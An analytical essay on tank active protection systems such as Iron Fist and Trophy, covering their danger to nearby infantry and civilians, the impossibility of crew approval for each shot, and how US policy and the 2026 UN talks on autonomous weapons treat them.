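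The size of the purchase is less certain. In its 2022 assessment, DOT&E described a plan to equip one brigade with 138 Bradleys. NEWSru reported contracts worth more than $200 million for one brigade, which would be about $1.4 million per vehicle. But Shephard Media's *Iron Fist active protection system ordered for Bradley upgrade* estimated a unit cost of $300,000 and suggested that one $127 million order might cover up to 360 systems. Either the contracts include a lot of spare interceptors, installation and support, or the army is buying enough for more than one brigade.

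Israel has put Iron Fist on the Eitan, a wheeled carrier that weighs about 35 tons and holds a crew of three and nine soldiers. Globes' *IDF unveils Eitan APC protected by Iron Fist* (2026) reported that the Israeli army first showed the Eitan with Iron Fist in an exercise by the Nahal infantry brigade in August 2026. The exercise shows that soldiers have the vehicles, but not that Iron Fist has stopped anything in combat.

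### What can injure people nearby

The most obvious danger is the interceptor itself. Drozd's rockets sprayed 3-gram metal slugs. Leaving the burst at an assumed 1,000 meters per second, each would carry about 1,500 joules, roughly as much as an assault-rifle bullet. A rough drag calculation suggests that a slug could still cause a serious wound about a hundred meters away, although by then the slugs would be so spread out that they would probably miss any one person. Iron Fist avoids most of this danger, but its blast can still injure someone close by. Walls can reflect the pressure and make it worse, so figures for open air understate the danger on a narrow street.

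The incoming weapon can still endanger soldiers on foot, whichever interceptor is used. Its warhead may explode when the interceptor hits it, turning its casing into fragments, and pieces that do not explode keep moving roughly toward the vehicle. Iron Fist may also knock a round off course with its warhead still live, and the round may then explode somewhere else. NEWSru's claim that blast produces fewer secondary fragments and lowers the risk to infantry is therefore plausible for the interceptor, but it does not cover the dangers from the incoming weapon.

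The interceptor could also hit a soldier climbing out of a hatch or standing next to the launcher, or the launch blast could injure him. He would have no useful warning.

Iron Fist protects the vehicle but not the people around it, so it will normally not fire at a grenade that is going to miss the Bradley and hit the squad beside it.

### How dangerous were the older systems?

Drozd had the worst reputation for endangering infantry because of its fragments. But the usual accounts give no casualty count or particular incident, so it is unclear whether Drozd injured many soldiers or officers only saw the danger in trials. The reactive armor that Soviet forces came to prefer was also dangerous, since it throws metal outward when it detonates.

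Arena's danger zone is usually given as 20 to 30 meters around the tank. Its charges burst above the incoming round and spray fragments downward, so the ground catches many of them, which may explain why the zone is smaller than the reach of a single slug. On most city streets, 30 meters would still extend past the buildings on both sides. This is a problem because the best argument for buying Arena was the destruction of Russian tanks in a city, Grozny. Infantry on foot are the usual defense against men with RPGs in buildings, and Arena would keep them from walking close to the tank.

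Rafael claims that Trophy's risk to dismounted troops is below 1%. This probability cannot be compared with a distance of 30 meters unless we know where the troops were standing. The 1% could be the chance that an interception injures anyone, or the chance that it injures a given soldier within some radius. For a squad of nine, a 1% risk to each soldier would mean about a 9% chance that at least one is hurt, if the risks were independent. The figure may also cover only Trophy's own projectiles, not debris from the incoming warhead. Its meaning also depends on whether "risk" refers to death, serious injury or any injury.

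Combat experience does not settle how great the risk to soldiers on foot is. Accounts of the 2014 Gaza war credit Trophy with dozens of interceptions and no injuries or false alarms, but the claim of no injuries seems to cover only tank crews. Even if it included everyone outside, a few dozen interceptions would be too few to confirm a risk below 1%. And if the tanks usually fought with no infantry nearby, the absence of injuries is weak evidence of what would happen to soldiers beside the ramp of a Bradley.

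DOT&E described American survivability tests that checked the Bradley for damage after an interception. Neither its 2018 nor its 2022 public account gives a safe distance for soldiers outside the vehicle or estimates how many an interception would injure.

### On or off?

When a Bradley stops under fire and lowers its ramp, Iron Fist may fire with soldiers a few meters away. The commander can prevent this by switching the system off, but the vehicle then loses its protection while it is stationary and soldiers are crowded behind it.

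US Army officials have argued that the incoming warhead may be a greater danger to soldiers on foot than the system that stops it. This is a good argument when a grenade is about to hit the hull next to them, because the explosion will happen in either case and stopping the round farther out may save both the squad and the crew.

The argument for automatic interception is weaker for people standing between the vehicle and the attacker. Without interception, the warhead would explode against the hull, perhaps well away from them. Trophy destroys rounds 10 to 30 meters out, which protects the crew but could bring the explosion closer to a soldier on that side.

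The army's reply also assumes an incoming warhead. If the system fires at a bird or debris, it exposes the soldiers to the interceptor for no benefit. As a rough illustration, suppose a system stops 85% of attacks, as the Israeli army estimates for Trophy, and that failed shots do no extra harm. With no false alarms, leaving it on is better for the soldiers outside as long as an average interception injures fewer of them than an average hit. With one false alarm for every real attack, and each false alarm as harmful as an interception, an interception would have to be less than about half as dangerous as a hit. The army's reply therefore depends on the false-alarm rate, which may rise as manufacturers adapt these systems to slow drones.

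Leaving the system on is probably still the better choice if an RPG is fired at a crowded ramp. It is harder to justify when the vehicle is parked among its own troops and an attack seems unlikely.

### Putting part of the system on standby

In September 2022 the army brought senior sergeants to Aberdeen Test Center in Maryland to try Iron Fist. They advised that the Bradley's commander should be able to select protection zones and put them on standby while soldiers get in or out. He could then, for example, stop the system from firing over the rear ramp while it kept protecting the front and sides.

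Defense News' *With issues resolved Bradley to get Iron Fist protection system* (2023) reported this as a suggested improvement, which implies that the version the sergeants used lacked the control or made it too hard to use. DOT&E recommended that the army consider the idea for the production system. Neither NEWSru nor Δημητράτος reports whether the Bradleys delivered in October 2026 have it.

The sergeants also wanted the system to alert the crew to near misses so that it could find and attack the shooter. This would also help the soldiers outside, because someone who has just missed the Bradley with a grenade may be reloading.

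Standby zones would still leave the vehicle and its soldiers at risk. An attacker who sees the ramp come down knows roughly where the soldiers are, and may guess that the system will not fire in that direction. A crew under fire could also forget to turn the zone back on once everyone is aboard. A control linked to the ramp might help, but soldiers on foot are still in danger after the ramp closes behind them, because they spread out, move around the vehicle and may come back from another side.

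Using these zones to protect civilians would be even harder. A commander knows when his own squad is about to get out, and he can train them to keep their distance. He may not know that a family is sheltering behind a wall 15 meters away, and the family is unlikely to know that the vehicle outside can fire without human approval.

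## Why crews cannot approve each shot, and how arms-control debates treat that

A crew almost never has time to approve the interception of an RPG. A rocket that averages 300 meters per second and comes from 100 meters away arrives in 0.33 seconds. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods and colleagues (2015) found that people took an average of about 0.23 seconds to press a button when they saw a signal, but those people were waiting for the signal and had nothing to decide. Drivers are a closer comparison. In *How Long Does It Take to Stop?*, Green (2000) reviewed braking studies and estimated that drivers take 1.25 seconds to react to an unexpected but ordinary signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and 1.5 seconds to react to a real surprise.

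The crew would have less than 0.33 seconds, because Trophy destroys a round 10 to 30 meters from the vehicle. A rocket fired from 100 meters covers the first 70 to 90 meters in 0.23 to 0.30 seconds, and the radar needs part of that time to calculate its path. A better sensor would not help much, because at 300 meters per second a rocket covers 375 meters in Green's 1.25 seconds, which is farther than the range at which most gunners fire an RPG.

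A guided missile launched from 5 kilometers away at 250 meters per second flies for 20 seconds, long enough for a commander to look at a screen and press a button. But the time available for approval depends on how early the sensor detects the missile. Arena's radar detects a threat about 50 meters away, which leaves 0.2 seconds. To give the commander three seconds, the system would have to detect the missile at least 750 meters before the interception point.

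A sensor that detected the launch flash could provide that warning. But the gunner steers the missile throughout its flight, so the system may not be able to determine which vehicle he is targeting until late in the flight. The commander would then be approving an interception only if the missile kept coming toward him, which is close to what he does when he switches the system on.

Lack of time is a weaker argument for automatic fire against drones. A first-person-view drone flying at 30 to 40 meters per second covers 200 meters in five to seven seconds. If the radar can detect something that small at 200 meters, a person could in principle check whether it is a drone or a bird, though in practice the crew may be busy or facing several drones at once. Still, adapting these systems to slower targets makes crew approval more feasible, and it also makes false alarms more likely.

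### The Budget Office's figures

Kempinski and Murphy of the Congressional Budget Office estimated in *Technical Challenges of the U.S. Army's Ground Combat Vehicle Program* (2012) how far away an attacker must be for an interception to work. By their figures, a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is launched from at least 400 meters away. For the RPG-7, a common Soviet-designed grenade launcher, the minimum is 30 to 100 meters. A system that reacts in 0.5 milliseconds could stop either weapon when fired from within 10 meters.

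The 400 meters cannot come from the reaction time alone. In 300 milliseconds, a missile flying at 250 meters per second travels 75 meters. To travel 400 meters in that time, it would have to fly at over 1,300 meters per second, much faster than typical anti-tank missiles. The other 325 meters may reflect the time needed to detect and track the missile, or the time the interceptor takes to reach it.

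The RPG figures, by contrast, are consistent with the grenade's speed. A grenade that covers 30 to 100 meters in 300 milliseconds is flying at 100 to 333 meters per second, about the range of speeds an RPG-7 reaches in flight. The estimates for missiles and grenades therefore probably rest on different assumptions, and the gap between them is a poor guide to how much harder missiles are to stop.

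Kempinski and Murphy also wrongly describe the 0.5-millisecond system as nearly 100 times faster than the other, when it is 600 times faster. The Budget Office does not put its working papers through its regular review and editing, which may be why the error remained.

The 0.5-millisecond figure probably describes the German system AMAP-ADS. Kempinski and Murphy's chart of the engagement draws on an article by Haug and Wagner and links to a website about AMAP-ADS. The 2009 Defense and Freedom blog post *Active Protection Suites (for AFV)* also summarizes an article by Haug, who worked on protection technology at the German defense ministry. AMAP-ADS was the only system in his comparison with a claimed reaction time in microseconds, and the blogger wondered whether it was too good to be true. The other hard-kill systems reacted in milliseconds. Soft-kill systems took seconds, so a person might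 have time to approve smoke or jamming.

Asking for approval adds the same delay under all of these assumptions. Each second a person spends deciding adds 300 meters to the minimum launch distance at which the system can stop a rocket flying at 300 meters per second. Even pressing a button without deliberating takes 0.23 seconds, which adds about 70 meters, and many ambushes in cities begin from closer than that.

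### What people still decide

People make their decisions before the system fires. Engineers choose its settings, and armies choose which vehicles carry it and what training the crews get. The commander controls the switch and any standby zones, and decides where to drive, which determines who will be nearby if the system fires.

In the best-known survey, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI, 2017), Boulanin and Verbruggen identified 17 hard-kill models and found that all 17 ran the whole engagement autonomously, from detection to firing. The survey predates the current version of Arena-M and the redesigned Iron Fist. It was probably incomplete even in 2017, since Haug had counted about 50 hard-kill projects a decade earlier, though many of those may never have gotten past the prototype stage. Still, there is little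 reason to expect an exception among systems built to stop RPGs, because they have so little time to fire.

The override that manufacturers and armies often point to lets the crew control how long the system operates, but gives them almost no control over a single shot. If the radar detects a rocket 50 meters away, traveling at 300 meters per second, and the interceptor has to meet it 10 meters from the tank, the crew has 0.13 seconds, which is too little time to cancel the shot. After a false alarm, the commander can switch the system off to prevent another, but only if he has understood what happened and the next one is at least a few seconds away. In the 2011 interception near Gaza, the crew was not even sure that anyone had fired at it.

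In March 2016, participants at an International Committee of the Red Cross expert meeting on autonomous weapons discussed Trophy. They heard that a crew activates it for a whole operation, not for each threat, and that no civilian casualties had been reported. The commander who activates it remains responsible for what it does.

The absence of reports of civilians wounded by Trophy's interceptors is only mildly reassuring. In a street where tanks, infantry and RPG gunners are all firing, it would be hard to trace a civilian's wound to an interceptor, and the army operating Trophy would be the main source of any such report.

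The commander is most clearly responsible for the decision he makes himself, which is whether the system is on. If he leaves it on while parked beside a crowded clinic, he can be held to account for taking a foreseeable risk. If it injures someone he had no way of knowing was there, he is responsible only as the person in charge of the vehicle. Such injuries are more likely when he activates the system for a whole operation, because the surroundings can change many times between that decision and the shot.

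### Does an active protection system count as an autonomous weapon?

A tank active protection system counts as an autonomous weapon under most definitions. It fits the Red Cross definition, and the predominant view is much the same, according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025). The US definition is similar. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in January 2023, the test is whether the weapon can act without further intervention by an operator. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by AWS* that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a check by another computer would not count as intervention.

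Trophy distinguishes rockets that will hit from rockets that will miss and fires a weapon only at those that will hit, so it does make a choice. Some people still object that "selecting a target" implies a choice among possible targets, while an APS only reacts to whatever is about to hit it, which makes Trophy closer to an airbag than to a drone hunting for tanks. Leaving Trophy out of the definition because its choice is simple would require a line between simple and complex selection, and nobody has found one that states accept.

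The US directive on autonomous weapons, reproduced with annotations by CNAS (2023), a Washington research institute, covers these systems but treats them leniently. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before they reach the troops. The directive exempts weapons that an operator supervises and that engage objects, not people, to defend a crewed vehicle or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Trophy and Iron Fist fit that description well, so they do not need the senior review, although the directive's general requirements for testing and human judgment still apply.

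The exemption in the 2012 version of the directive covered the defense of occupied places and vehicles. The 2023 version extended it to the defense of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles, again only against objects. Someone must still supervise the system but may be kilometers away.

### The United Nations talks

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting what a set of rules on lethal autonomous weapons might contain. Their December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have counted a weapon as autonomous if it could identify, select and engage a target without a human operator carrying out those tasks, even if the target's parameters were set in advance or the weapon was used only against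 objects. But the draft left open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems," which states could have used to exempt active protection.

The same draft would have had states limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. An APS fits most of these limits because it attacks only approaching objects, within tens of meters of the vehicle, and runs out of interceptors after a few shots. It fits the limit on duration less well, since a crew can leave it on for a whole operation. The draft also called for timely deactivation, which the off switch allows between shots, and for preventing a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example through machine learning.

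On September 4, 2026, the group adopted its final report by consensus. The new definition, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers a system that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without intervention by its operator. This seems at first to exclude active protection systems, because destroying a rocket kills nobody.

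However, the chair told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. He said the group had considered and not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function, so a state could not exempt Trophy just by calling it defensive. He also said that a weapon stays within the definition if people give it only a category of targets and it selects which objects in that category to attack. Fast objects about to hit the tank appear to be such a category.

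The remaining question is whether an APS can engage a rocket in a way that results in loss of life. Fragments or blast can kill someone standing nearby. Kempinski and Murphy also noted that Trophy fires back along the direction of the attack, so at short range its projectiles might hit the person who launched the weapon, which they called a "revenge kill." On the chair's reading, that capability probably brings Trophy within the definition. A state could reply that the definition refers to killing by attacking the target, not to side effects. The published wording, which the chair called a working characterization, does not settle this.

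Before the report was adopted, Turkey stated for the record its understanding that the paragraph on human control does not rule out autonomous functions that a person has authorized in advance, "including for self-protection and navigation." No other country has to accept this reading, but it shows how a government can join the consensus and keep its active protection systems regardless of how the definition is settled.

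The definition matters less in practice than it appears to, because even the strongest advocates of new rules do not propose to ban active protection systems (APS). In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to use the rest only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles. An APS that fires at missiles and rockets would meet both conditions. The ICRC is concerned about objects whose use can change, unlike that of a rocket in flight, such as a bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. But the final draft had dropped the restriction to objects that are military by nature, so it did not limit other autonomous weapons to the kind of narrow target set that makes active protection easy to accept.

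The report then went to the convention's review conference in Geneva, scheduled for November 16 to 20 (Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026). Governments had already disagreed about the next step at a September preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty and complained that a few delegations had forced late changes to the report. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

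Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favor of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, and its 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. So the September definition is not binding, and each country's own policy still governs its active protection systems.

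### Are these systems a precedent?

Active protection is a good example for supporters of autonomous weapons, because armies have used it in combat for fifteen years with little public objection. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues more generally that the duty to distinguish military targets from civilians limits when and where an army may use autonomous weapons, but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing ones. Active protection supports this claim, since a ban on every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself would leave tank crews exposed to RPGs.

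How far the precedent extends depends on why people accept these systems. They do so partly because the task is narrow. The system has to recognize a fast object on a collision course, which radar can measure directly, and does not have to judge whether a person is a soldier or is trying to surrender. Radar can still misclassify objects. Kempinski and Murphy recount that the radar of the Sergeant York, an American anti-aircraft gun, once classified a latrine's ventilation fan as a possible threat. An APS is harder to fool in this way because it looks for objects flying toward the tank.

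Another reason is that the system targets objects such as rockets and missiles, so a mistaken identification is much less serious than it would be for a weapon that seeks out vehicles with people inside. People near the interception are still at risk because the system does not take them into account, even though it does not target them.

The presence of a crew is a more doubtful argument. The crew can see some of its surroundings and switch the system off, and it has an obvious right to defend itself. But the crew gets most of the benefit while people outside bear much of the risk, so it has a strong reason to leave the system on. The American exemption for uncrewed vehicles also suggests that governments will not treat a crew on board as essential. Endangering a bystander is harder to justify when the vehicle is empty, because the system is then protecting property.

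Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts are the best-known critics of using existing weapons as a precedent. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they argue that decades of automation in air defense have made it seem normal for operators to have only a nominal role in decisions to fire. In their view, an operator with real control must understand how the system works, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice of target. They examine disasters in which such control failed, including cases in which American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

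Their evidence concerns air defense, not tanks. A Patriot operator may have time to question a target, so a design or training program that discourages questioning takes away control he could have had. A tank commander facing an RPG never has time for that control. The possible mistakes also differ. Air-defense missiles have destroyed airliners many kilometers away, while an APS that fires at a bird endangers people within tens of meters.

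But by Bode and Watts's criteria, active protection does worse than air defense. A crew can learn the system's general rules, though makers keep many details secret. The crew often does not know what is happening when the system fires, and it can never question the individual shot. If governments call this "human supervision" and then accept the same phrase for weapons with more time and more dangerous targets, they will have done what Bode and Watts warn about. There is little direct evidence that active protection has already had this effect. The wider American exemption perhaps comes closest, but it still excludes attacks on people.

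Armies are most likely to extend the precedent of firing without human approval on the same vehicle. Trophy's radar already estimates where a shot came from, and the crew decides whether to fire back. An army could connect that estimate to a remotely controlled machine gun and save several seconds, which might matter if the attacker is reloading. But the gun would be firing at a person, who might not be the attacker, and the third-of-a-second deadline for stopping the rocket would already have passed.
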